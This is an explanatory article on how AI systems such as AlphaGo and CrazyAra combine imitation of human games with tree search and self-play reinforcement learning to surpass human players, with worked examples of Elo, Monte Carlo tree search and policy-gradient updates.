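# Training on human examples first, then using search or reinforcement learning to exceed human skill

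## How a system that starts by copying people can end up better than them

Many game-playing programs and language models learn in two steps. Developers first train a neural network on records of what people did, such as the moves of strong players or ordinary written text, until it predicts those records well. They then improve it by search, which examines possible continuations before choosing one, or by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they led to success. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, went through both steps before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, four games to one in March 2016. Language models that solve mathematics problems also learn from human text before developers reward them for correct answers.

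Training a network to match human moves seems a poor start for a system meant to outplay people, because it penalizes the network for disagreeing with the human even when its own choice was better. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, warned that human data may limit how well systems trained this way can perform. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, started from the same worry that a model that only imitates might, at best, match an expert. If so, skill beyond the human level has to come from something other than agreement with humans.

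Go is the standard example. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. There is no hidden information. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. This means there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess. No computer can check them all, so a program needs a way to judge which moves to consider and which positions are good.

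A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability p(a|s) to each possible action a in a situation s. In a Go position, for example, a policy might give 40% to one corner move, 25% to another, and a small share of the rest to each of the other legal moves.

A value function estimates the expected final result from a given position. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. A position's value always depends on the policy used to play it out. A small lead may be safe between two professionals but mean very little between beginners. Under perfect play by both sides, every position has one fixed value, but nobody can compute it for Go.

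### What imitation rewards, and what reinforcement learning rewards

For the imitation stage, developers collect pairs of a situation s and the action a that a human chose in it. They train the network to maximize the average of log p(a|s) over all the pairs, where p(a|s) is the probability the network assigns to the human's action. Using natural logarithms, a pair contributes −0.69 if that probability is 50% and −4.6 if it is 1%, so the largest penalties come from human actions to which the network assigned very low probabilities. The trained network is the imitation policy.

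The imitation objective does not depend on who won the game. A human move that lost the game counts as much as one that won it. The network scores best when it reproduces the frequencies of human moves, whatever their quality. If 70% of players choose move A in some position and 30% choose move B, the ideal imitation policy gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, even if B wins by force.

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the results of its actions instead of on human choices. The system acts, the rules of the game or some other check score the outcome, and training makes the actions more likely if the outcome was good and less likely if it was bad. In AlphaGo, this update is similar to the one used for imitation. The imitation stage adjusts the network to raise log p(a|s) for the human's move. The reinforcement learning stage makes the same kind of adjustment for a move the network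 itself played, multiplied by the game's result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues describe this as changing the goal from predicting accurately to winning.

Reinforcement learning gives a system less feedback than imitation does. Imitation supplies a target for every position, whereas a game of Go supplies only a win or loss after some 150 moves, with no indication of which moves deserved the credit. This is a good part of why systems copy people first, and Silver and colleagues cite the fast learning and immediate feedback that human moves provide.

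The games for reinforcement learning usually come from self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent is then always about as strong as the agent, and only computing power limits the number of games. According to the survey, however, self-play can settle on strategies that are not the best available, and it needs a great deal of computation.

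### Where the extra skill comes from

Looking ahead is one way a program can choose better moves than its imitation policy would, using the same network. Before it moves, the program follows possible continuations, evaluates where they lead and prefers the moves that still look good after this search.

The system can also learn from results instead of from human choices. A win counts the same whether or not a human would have played that way, so this training can make the system more likely to choose moves that are rare in the human records.

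The remaining source of improvement is training the network to imitate the stronger moves it finds through lookahead, so that the next round of lookahead starts from a better first guess.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named this last loop expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and their account largely explains how a system that starts by copying people can surpass them. In each round, the network copies the search instead of a person, so its skill is limited by the strength of the search. But the search uses the network, so a better network makes the search stronger and raises the limit for the next round.

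A system may use one, two or all three of these sources. A developer who adds search to an imitation policy without training it further relies on lookahead alone. The AlphaGo of 2016 combined lookahead with feedback from results. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained without human games, used all three. Lookahead takes computation at every move and its benefit disappears when the search is turned off, while the other two sources change the network permanently.

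### The Elo scale

To tell how much each ingredient adds, researchers need a common measure of strength. For games it is usually Elo, a rating scale that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins:

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. For a lead of 230 points, 10^(−230/400) is about 0.27, and 1/1.27 is about 79%. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In games with draws, a draw counts as half a win. The 400 is a convention. According to the course notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), Elo wanted a 200-point lead to mean a winning chance of about 75%, and 400 comes close. The original Go papers print the formula with e in place of 10, but that version would give 64% for a 230-point lead, and the AlphaGo paper's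 figure of 79% fits only base ten.

AlphaGo Zero's ratings show both the use and the limits of the scale. Silver and colleagues rated its network at 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and at 5,185 when the same network guided a search. This comparison isolates the effect of lookahead more cleanly than any other in the program's ratings. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the weaker version would win about one game in 200,000, but nobody played enough games to check. The ratings come from a tournament that also included programs of intermediate strength, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference in strength.

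Ratings are also meaningful only within the group of players whose games produced them. A program that plays mostly against closely related programs can earn a rating that is a poor guide to how it would do against people. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's results against human professionals in the calculation because they found that the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high. Giving each player a single number also assumes that players can be ranked in order, which is impossible when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as happens in rock-paper-scissors and some larger games.

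### What "surpassing humans" can mean

The phrase covers at least three achievements, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Beating the average person in the training data is the easiest goal, and imitation alone can achieve it. Zhang and colleagues worked out the conditions under which imitation can also beat every person in the data. Suppose that each of several players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and that a network learns their combined frequencies perfectly. If the network picks moves at random according to those frequencies, its score is the average of the players' scores, so it provably cannot beat the best player.

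A network trained to copy people can play better than them if it nearly always chooses its most probable move. Suppose three players find the winning move in some position with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their errors are spread over various other moves. The network learns the average, a probability of 0.6 for the winning move. Sampling from its probabilities finds that move 60% of the time, less often than the best player does, but always choosing the most probable move finds it every time. This works like a vote among the players, in which their individual errors cancel out.

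Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained each network only on games by players below a certain rating (on Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo). Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose their most likely move. The gain was concentrated in a small number of positions, which fits the idea that voting removes the occasional bad blunder. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. The researchers suspect that better players differ less in their mistakes, and voting can't correct an error that most of the players share. In common positions, they did find less variety in the moves of the stronger groups.

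Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add two more ways a model trained by imitation can outperform each of the people it copies. People tend to write about what they know, so a model can learn law mostly from lawyers and cryptography mostly from cryptographers. It can also combine facts that no single person knew all of. They tested the voting effect with invented facts and simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and erred independently on the rest, the trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly, far more than any one expert, though real people's mistakes are seldom so independent. In each of these cases, too, the knowledge the model drew on was already in its training data.

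Beating the best living person is a much harder standard. The chess networks above fall far short of it, since even the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish that they faced was rated slightly higher than they were. AlphaGo's first well-known victory, five games to none against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, did not meet it either, because Fan Hui was a professional of the second rank (2 dan). The 4–1 result against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, came much closer. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals in January 2017, which leaves little doubt that it met the standard. Such a win doesn't show that a program has found new moves, since it could in principle win with entirely familiar ones by making fewer mistakes than anyone alive.

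The third achievement is to find something that no person had found. The discovery also has to be good, since even a program that moves at random will soon reach positions nobody has seen. In training, AlphaGo Zero arrived at standard corner sequences that professionals already used, then came to prefer variations that Silver and colleagues report were previously unknown. Because the program was so strong, its preference is decent evidence that the variations are good. Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2020), also describes Go players who study AlphaGo's games for its unusual moves. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their chess networks made such discoveries, and they state explicitly that removing errors is not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert.

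### Skill supplied and traits passed on

It is also easy to confuse how much of the finished system's skill came from the imitation stage with which of its human traits came from that stage.

The direct way to measure how much human examples contribute to a system's skill is to train it again without them and compare. The examples may let the system reach a given level sooner without changing its final level. They may be necessary for it to learn at all, if a system that starts from random behaviour almost never succeeds and so has nothing to reinforce. Or they may hold the system back, if habits learned from the human records keep it from finding better play. A comparison after one day of training can therefore give the opposite result from one after a month.

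Traits need to be measured differently, by how closely the system's choices resemble those of people: how often it picks the move a human would, which openings it favours, and which mistakes it shares. A system's resemblance to people may not match how much of its strength came from human examples. A program might owe almost none of its final strength to human games and still open the way the human players did, while another that could not have started without those games might end up with none of the players' recognisable habits.

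## Predicting human moves, and what search adds

AlphaGo's imitation stage began with 160,000 games that people had played online on the KGS Go Server. The players ranked from 6 to 9 dan on the server's scale, which makes them at least strong amateurs. Of these games, 35.4% were handicap games between players of unequal strength. Silver and colleagues extracted 29.4 million positions from the games, each with the move the human chose. They set aside the first million positions as a test and trained the network on the other 28.4 million. They also added every rotation and reflection of each position, since a Go board has no fixed top or left side.

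The network has 13 layers. Its input describes each of the board's 361 points with 48 numbers, which encode such things as the colour of the stone there, how many turns ago it was played, and how many empty points adjoin its group. It outputs a probability for every legal move. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs) and ran for 340 million steps of 16 positions each, or about 24 passes through the enlarged collection.

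On the test positions, the network's most probable move matched the human's move 57.0% of the time. The best earlier program scored 44.4%, and a random guess among 250 legal moves would be right 0.4% of the time. No network could score 100%, because strong players often choose different moves in the same position.

Without any search, the imitation policy played at about the level of the better Go programs of the time. In the AlphaGo team's tournament, its rating was 1,517, compared with 1,298 for Pachi, the strongest open-source program, and 2,908 for the European champion Fan Hui.

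### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in strength

To see how prediction accuracy relates to playing strength, Silver and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and with different inputs. Each one played against the network that AlphaGo used in its matches, which had 192 filters (pattern detectors) per layer. The networks first chose moves directly, without search, and then played again with each one guiding AlphaGo's full search.

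| Network | Human moves predicted | Games won without search | Games won with search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 filters, stone colours only | 47.6% | 25% | 15% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 filters, stone colours and recent moves | 54.7% | 30% | 34% | 4.8 ms |
| 128 filters, all inputs | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters, all inputs (match version) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
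| 256 filters, all inputs | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, average over 2 orientations | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 ms |
| 256 filters, average over 8 orientations | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

Going from 128 to 256 filters raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, from 54.6% to 55.9%, but raised the share of games won without search from 36% to 67%, a gain of more than 220 Elo points. This is less surprising given that a single bad move can lose a game of Go. Each player makes about 75 moves per game, so 1.3 percentage points amount to roughly one more expert-like move per game.

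Accuracy is still an imperfect guide to strength, as the rows for the 192-filter networks show. Adding information about recent moves raised accuracy by 7 points, but the network won only 5% more games when playing without search. Adding the remaining inputs, which cover captures and similar tactical facts, raised accuracy by less than one point, but the network won 20% more games. This is probably because people tend to answer their opponent's last move, so knowing that move helps a lot in predicting where a person will play but less in finding the best move.

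The most accurate network was a bad choice for the full program because it was slow, as the last column shows. It reached 57.0% by averaging its answers over all eight orientations of each position, which took more than eleven times as long as a single evaluation by AlphaGo's match network. With limited time per move, the program could then examine far fewer continuations, and it won only 5% of its games. The smallest network lost clearly without search but came out slightly ahead with it because it was so fast. The match network, at 55.4%, was a compromise between the two.

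### Why predicting the winner was harder

A program that looks ahead also needs a value function to judge the positions it reaches. The obvious way to get one from human records is to train a network to predict, from each position, who went on to win. When Silver and colleagues tried this, the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted and actual results) was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

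Such a gap is typical of overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does much worse on others. The 29 million positions came from only 160,000 games, about 184 per game. Successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could learn to recognize a game and recall its winner. Predicting moves is less prone to this because every position has its own move to predict.

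The researchers nearly closed the gap by training on 30 million positions, each from a separate game. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This took almost 200 times as many games as the human collection held, so the program had to generate them by playing itself. Human games alone were enough to train AlphaGo's policy network but not its value network, at least in the number available.

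### How far copying alone can go

The voting effect lets a network that always picks its most probable move outplay its teachers. Zhang and colleagues proved that the effect doesn't require several teachers. Suppose one player finds the best move most of the time and otherwise moves at random. The errors are spread over all the other moves, so the best move remains the most probable one, and a network that always chooses it plays perfectly.

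In practice the gain is smaller. The researchers measured it over 100 games against Stockfish at a low setting, using their chess network trained on players rated up to 1000. When the network always played its most probable move, it matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% when it sampled moves by probability. Playing the most probable move also raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move.

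Voting can't correct mistakes that most teachers share, and Abreu and colleagues point out that people who aren't experts on a subject often do share them. Learning each subject mostly from the people who know it gets around this. For two teachers a and b, the researchers proved that this route requires

average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0,

where r is how well a teacher does on a given question and g is the share of the examples on that question that come from that teacher. In game records, this could hold if players mostly choose openings they know well.

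Neither route helps with a good move that almost nobody plays. If only one strong player in 10,000 would choose it, it loses every vote, and an ideal imitation policy gives it a probability of 0.0001. To prefer such a move, a program has to find out what happens after it is played.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

AlphaGo does this with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a form of lookahead that grows a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers:

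- P, the prior, which is the probability that the policy network gave the move before the search examined it
- n, the number of times the search has tried the move
- Q, the average result of those tries, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win

The program then runs thousands of simulations. Each one goes from the root of the tree to a leaf and back in four steps.

**Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

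Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position and c is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set at 5. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search is busy with others. When it is the opponent's turn in the tree, the program scores the moves from the opponent's point of view, so it assumes good replies.

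**Expansion.** At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position and runs the policy network on it once to get priors for its moves. AlphaGo waited until it had reached a position about 40 times before doing so, because the network couldn't keep up with the rest of the search. In the meantime, a simpler policy supplied provisional priors.

**Evaluation.** AlphaGo estimated the result from the new position in two ways and averaged them. One estimate came from the value network. The other came from a rollout, in which the program quickly played the game to the end and recorded who won. A separate small policy chose the rollout moves. It matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of the main network's 3 milliseconds.

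**Backup.** The program carries the estimate back along the path it took. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to n and updates Q to include the estimate.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often. Silver and colleagues preferred this to the move with the highest average value, Q, because an average over a few tries can be high by luck.

Search improves on the network's initial prediction because positions later in the game are easier to judge. If the network assigns a high prior to a move that loses a group of stones ten moves later, enough simulations will reach the loss, the move's Q will fall, and the search will shift to other moves. The priors keep the amount of computation manageable. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov. Silver and colleagues attribute this to choosing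 positions more intelligently with the policy network and judging them more precisely with the value network.

### How long an unlikely move has to wait

The selection formula also determines how long the search goes without trying a move that people rarely play. For example, a position might have two moves that matter, with c set at 5 as in AlphaGo. The favoured move has a prior of 0.5 and a value that stays at 0.2. The rarely played move has a prior of 0.01 and starts with a value of 0, since the search hasn't tried it yet.

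After 50 simulations, all spent on the favoured move, its score is 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 × √50 / 51, or about 0.55. The neglected move scores 5 × 0.01 × √50, or about 0.35, so the search stays with the favourite. After 90 simulations the favourite's bonus has shrunk and its score is down to 0.46, while the neglected move has reached 0.47 and gets its first try. With a smaller prior, the wait is much longer:

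| Prior of the neglected move | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 90 |
| 0.001 | about 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | about 170,000 |
| 0 | never |

Once the favourite's bonus is negligible, the search tries the neglected move when 5 × P × √N exceeds 0.2. Because the neglected move's score grows only with the square root of N, the search takes nearly a hundred times longer to try a move whose prior is ten times smaller. If the prior is exactly zero, the score stays at zero, and the search will never try the move while the favourite looks better than even.

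Given unlimited time, MCTS will in theory find the best move whatever the priors, as long as they are non-zero. AlphaGo had only a few seconds or minutes to search. Its rollouts ran at about 1,000 simulations per second per processor thread on an empty board, so 40 threads would run about 200,000 in five seconds. At that speed, a move with a prior of 0.0001 is first tried just before the five seconds run out.

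What happens next depends on the first few results. Suppose the neglected move has a prior of 0.001, so the search first tries it after 2,500 simulations. If the result is 0.4 and later results are similar, the move scores well above the favourite, receives almost every simulation from then on, and becomes the most-tried move after about 5,000 simulations in total. But if the first result is −0.1, perhaps because the move only works with an exact follow-up that the search hasn't found yet, the search doesn't try it again until about simulation 16,000.

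The wait is also longer if the program initially scores an untried move as a loss (−1) instead of an even game (0). In this example, it rises from 90 to about 670 simulations for a prior of 0.01, and from 2,500 to about 59,000 for a prior of 0.001. Raising c can shorten these waits, but the search then spends more of its time on bad moves.

### Move 37

Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is the best-known case of a program playing a move that people almost never would. Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), who leads Google DeepMind, says that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. He describes the move as going beyond mimicking human experts.

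Google based the figure on "our data" and didn't explain the calculation. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui took its priors from the network trained to predict human moves, so the search probably started with a prior close to 1 in 10,000 for this move. The exact prior was different because AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them. A prior that low could not have led AlphaGo to choose the move, so it must have done so because it evaluated the positions that followed as good.

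Those evaluations relied partly on AlphaGo's value network, which had learned from games the program played against itself. Move 37 is therefore stronger evidence for what search can do with a good value function than for what it can do with human examples.

Lee played a similar move in the fourth game of the match. Google estimated that his move 78 also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it led to AlphaGo's only loss of the match. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page says the move became known as "God's Touch". A program could miss such a move because of the selection formula, which applies to the opponent's replies as well as the program's own moves. Positions deep in the tree receive only a small share of the simulations, so the search may never try an unlikely reply there. Google did not publish enough about the game to show whether this happened.

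### CrazyAra, a test without reinforcement learning

*Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019) describes CrazyAra, a program that combines imitation with search and is a cleaner test of that combination because it uses no self-play. Crazyhouse follows the rules of chess, except that a captured piece changes colour and the player who took it can later drop it on an empty square instead of making a normal move. Players therefore have many more options per turn than in chess. Draws are rare, and a single oversight often loses the game.

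The researchers trained CrazyAra on 569,537 Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 2,000, with an average rating of about 2,280. The dataset was smaller and lower in quality than ideal. Twenty very active players took part in 46% of the games. In 45% of the games, each player had only one minute for all their moves, so blunders were common and some players won from losing positions because their opponent ran out of time.

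After a day and a half of training, the network predicted 60.4% of the human moves in games it hadn't seen. In 1,000 positions where a player could give checkmate in one move, its top-ranked move was checkmate about 95% of the time. These positions had an average of 116 legal moves.

The same network learned to predict the winner from human games, the task that had caused trouble for AlphaGo. Czech and colleagues gave this part of the training a hundredth of its normal weight to keep the network from memorizing results. The finished network predicted the winner correctly in about 69% of positions. Part of the remaining error comes from the data, because in games this fast the player with the better position often loses. CrazyAra's search relied on this rough value function and used no rollouts.

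#### The match against the world champion

On December 21, 2018, CrazyAra won four of five games against Justin Tan, the 2017 crazyhouse world champion. Tan was rated more than 400 points above the average player in the training data. Each side had five minutes plus 15 seconds per move, and CrazyAra examined about 250 positions per second, or a few thousand per move.

Five games are too few to show that CrazyAra was the stronger player. If two players are equally good and never draw, each has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. The games were also informal, and CrazyAra played White in three of them. Moving first is a bigger advantage in crazyhouse than in chess, and White won four of the five games.

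The result is much better evidence that CrazyAra had surpassed the average player it learned from. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below Tan would win one game in eleven, and would win at least four games of a five-game match about once in 3,000 matches. This assumes that Tan's rating fairly measures play at this speed, but even a large error would leave the average player with very little chance.

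The time control could have affected the result in either direction. Five minutes plus increments is fast for a game this complicated, and people make more tactical mistakes when they hurry. A slower match would have given Tan more time to catch his mistakes. It would also have given CrazyAra more simulations, although Czech and colleagues found that long games exposed a flaw in the version that played Tan. To save time, that version permanently dropped any move whose prior was below 0.1% if its first evaluation was no better than the previous position's. In slow games, this made it discard a key move that would have stopped a threatened checkmate.

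#### What the search contributed

Czech and colleagues measured the effect of search by having CrazyAra play against itself with the same network but different numbers of simulations per move. With 1,600 simulations, it won 80 games out of 100 against the version with 800, a lead of about 240 Elo points. With 2,400, it won 93, lost 6 and drew 1, a lead of about 460. The margins of error are wide (89 and 169 points), but more lookahead clearly made the same imitation policy much stronger. They suggest that the effect is larger than in chess because crazyhouse has fewer draws and more opportunities to blunder.

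In another position, White is far ahead but has to stop two threats of checkmate. The only first move that works is to drop a knight on a particular square, giving check, and White has to follow it with several more exact moves. The network ranked this move 53rd out of 73 and gave it a probability of 0.0000269. The standard search didn't try it once in more than 10,000 simulations, even though the test slightly raised the prior of every move to encourage exploration. With a few thousand simulations per move, CrazyAra would have missed it in a real game.

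When the search did try the knight drop, the move looked good at first and then worse, because the simulations continued with the wrong follow-up moves. Its value recovered only after the search found White's correct answers to each of Black's attempts. The same difficulty arises in the worked example, where a disappointing early result keeps a good move out of the search for thousands of simulations.

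Of the changes the researchers tried, raising the priors of moves that give check led the search to the knight drop soonest. This simple rule draws on knowledge of the game, since checks often matter in crazyhouse. The researchers also increased the bonus for untried moves and changed the value those moves start with. When untried moves counted as draws, a program in a losing position wasted time on them, because each one looked better than the moves it had already examined. Counting them as losses fixed this but delayed the search of unlikely moves even further.

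#### Against other programs

With these changes, CrazyAra played ten games against each of the 13 programs from the 2017 crazyhouse computer championship, all on the same ordinary laptop processor. It won at least nine of the ten games against twelve of them, although it examined only 330 positions per second and most of the others examined hundreds of thousands or millions. It lost all ten games to the thirteenth, a version of Stockfish adapted to crazyhouse, which examined about 4.6 million positions per second, roughly 14,000 times as many as CrazyAra.

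Czech and colleagues then continued the training with 121,571 games that Stockfish had played against itself, so the program was now learning from a much stronger player than the humans it had imitated before. The resulting program, CrazyAraFish, won three games against Stockfish, drew one and lost six. The stronger examples probably explain part of the improvement, but the two matches weren't comparable because CrazyAraFish ran on a GPU, which let it examine about four times as many positions per second, and had more time per move and more evenly balanced starting positions.

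## AlphaGo's self-play stage and what it contributed

After the imitation stage, Silver and colleagues copied AlphaGo's policy network and trained the copy by self-play to produce the RL policy. The copy started with the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's output, so at first it played exactly as the imitation policy did. It then played 1.28 million games in 10,000 batches of 128, and the researchers adjusted its weights after each batch. That was eight times as many games as in the human collection, yet self-play took one day on 50 GPUs, compared with three weeks for imitation.

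### The update

During these games the network chose its moves at random according to its own probabilities, without looking ahead. After each batch, the researchers replayed the games and changed the weights by

Δρ = (α/n) · Σ over games · Σ over moves · (z − v(s)) · ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ

where ρ stands for the weights, n is the number of games (128), α sets the size of the step, and z is the result, +1 or −1, for the player who made the move. The last factor is the direction in which the weights have to change to make move a more probable in position s. The factor before it determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. This method is called REINFORCE, and it belongs to a family known as policy-gradient methods.

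Training adjusts every move in a game according to the game's result, so it makes a blunder more likely if the network won and a brilliant move less likely if it lost. These errors cancel out only over many games. If the network wins 55 of the 100 games in which it plays a certain move, the 45 decreases offset 45 of the 55 increases, leaving a net gain of 10 increases.

The baseline v(s) estimates the result the player could already expect in that position. Suppose the network wins 90% of its games from some position, for an average result of 0.8. Without a baseline, a win makes every move the network played more likely by the full amount, so almost any move it plays from there is reinforced, including poor ones. With a baseline of 0.8, the factor that scales the update is only 0.2 after a win and −1.8 after a loss. The average square of this factor falls from 1 to 0.36, so the updates are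 less noisy.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all moves in a position add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and the average of ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ over the network's own choices is zero. The baseline depends only on the position, so multiplying this average by it still gives zero.

Silver and colleagues had no value network when they first ran this stage, so they set the baseline to zero. They later ran it again with the value network as the baseline, which made the policy slightly stronger.

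The network played against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. The pool of opponents started with only the imitation policy, and the researchers added the current version every 500 batches, about 20 times over the whole run. A network that plays only its latest version can learn tricks that beat that opponent but fail against others. A varied pool reduces the reward for such tricks.

### Why self-play narrows a policy

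The imitation stage rewards a network for reproducing the spread of human choices, while the policy-gradient stage rewards it for winning. If one move wins 52% of the time and another 51%, the policy-gradient network does best on average by always playing the first, even though both are good.

The update is also weak for moves that the network rarely plays. With two candidate moves, the average increase in the better one's score is proportional to p(1 − p)d, where p is its current probability and d is its advantage in average result. At p = 0.0001, the increase is 2,500 times smaller than at p = 0.5. In practice, a policy rarely tries its low-probability moves at all, as Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*.

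AlphaGo's 1.28 million self-play games gave it little chance to test moves that were very unlikely under the imitation policy. A position that came up in one game out of a thousand would have appeared about 1,280 times. A move with a probability of 0.0001 would most likely never have been played there, so self-play could not have tested how good it was. The network can learn something about such a move from similar positions, but this kind of training works mostly by choosing among moves that were already plausible under the imitation policy.

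### How much stronger the RL policy was

The RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy, a lead of about 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move while the RL policy used no search.

AlphaGo's imitation policy won 55% of its games against Pachi in the team's tournament, where Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. The increase from 55% to 85% after self-play is a gain of about 270 Elo points, close to the result of the direct games between the two policies. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives the imitation policy's win rate against Pachi as only 11%, but that figure belongs to an earlier network, the best that researchers had previously trained on human moves alone. Using 11% as the starting point would inflate the gain to more than 660 points.

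Wu and colleagues also rebuilt the training pipeline for their own Go program, CGI. After one round of policy-gradient training without a baseline, their policy won 70% of its games against Pachi, compared with AlphaGo's 85%. The method therefore worked for another team with far less hardware, though less well.

### The weaker policy guided the search better

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's search played better with priors from the imitation policy than with priors from the RL policy, even though the imitation policy lost four games out of five when the two played each other directly. They didn't publish figures for the comparison in search. They say this is "presumably" because humans select a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Plaat calls the result curious and treats the explanation as speculation.

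The conjecture fits the way the search works. A policy that guides a search only has to give the best move enough probability for the search to examine it, while a policy that plays alone has to rank that move first. For example, the imitation policy might give two good moves priors of 0.5 and 0.3. With the constants from the previous section's worked example, the search tries the second move almost at once. If self-play has pushed those priors to 0.98 and 0.001, the search first tries the second move after about 3,300 simulations. This delay does no harm when the favoured move is best, but when it isn't, the search has little chance to correct the mistake, especially deep in the tree, where each position gets only a few simulations.

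*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) puts this in a more general form. If y(a) is the share of simulations that goes to move a, and q(a) is the move's estimated value, the search comes close to choosing the shares that maximize

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(prior, y)

The second term is a KL penalty, which grows as the shares move away from the priors. Its weight λ shrinks as the number of simulations increases, so the search relies more on the values it has found. But when two moves look equally good, the formula always divides simulations between them in proportion to their priors, so a move whose prior is 1/300 of the other's gets 1/300 as many simulations.

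Another possible explanation is based on an objection that Soemers and colleagues raise to ordinary policy-gradient training. The RL policy learned from games that it played to the end without lookahead. Suppose the best move in a position starts a complicated fight, and the network usually loses such fights. Self-play will then teach it to avoid the move, even though a program with search could win the fight. The human players in the training data did look ahead, so their moves may be better suggestions for a program that also looks ahead.

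The closest experiments tested policies in a different role, choosing the moves in rollouts. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver found that on a 9 by 9 Go board, rollouts with a learned policy gave worse results than rollouts with a weaker, handwritten one. Soemers and colleagues compared two kinds of learned policy in nine board games. One copied how a tree search had divided its simulations among moves. The other was trained with a policy-gradient method, modified so that each move only had to work out well when a search played the rest of the game. The policy-gradient kind was stronger on its own and concentrated its probability on fewer moves.

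In rollouts, however, it was never the better of the two in ten tests against a plain tree search. It was clearly worse in two of them, winning 18% of games instead of 28% at Gomoku and 63% instead of 76.5% at Knightthrough. Since the altered training avoids the problem of fights that the network can't handle alone, this is some evidence that concentration itself does harm. The evidence is indirect because rollouts need to give a fair estimate of who is winning, which is a different job from suggesting moves.

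In the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the network that proposed moves to the search had learned from human games only. Summaries often leave this out. Hassabis, for example, writes that AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible from human games and then from games against itself.

### How self-play entered the program through the value network

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on game-playing programs, describes AlphaGo's RL policy as an intermediary for training the value network, which estimated who would win if the RL policy played both sides from a given position. The RL policy never chose a move in AlphaGo's matches.

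The network needed about 30 million positions from separate games to avoid memorizing results. Silver and colleagues generated each game in three phases:

1. They picked a random number U between 1 and 450, and the imitation policy played the first U − 1 moves.
2. The program made one completely random legal move.
3. The RL policy played both sides until the game ended.

DeepMind kept only one position from each game, the one right after the random move, together with the final result. The imitation policy and the random move made the positions more varied, and some were positions that no sensible player would reach. Because the RL policy made every move after the recorded position, the result was still a fair sample of how that policy would do from there.

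Training on these positions took a week on 50 GPUs. Producing the games also took a lot of computing. Wu and colleagues needed about three weeks on four GPUs to generate 30 million of their own.

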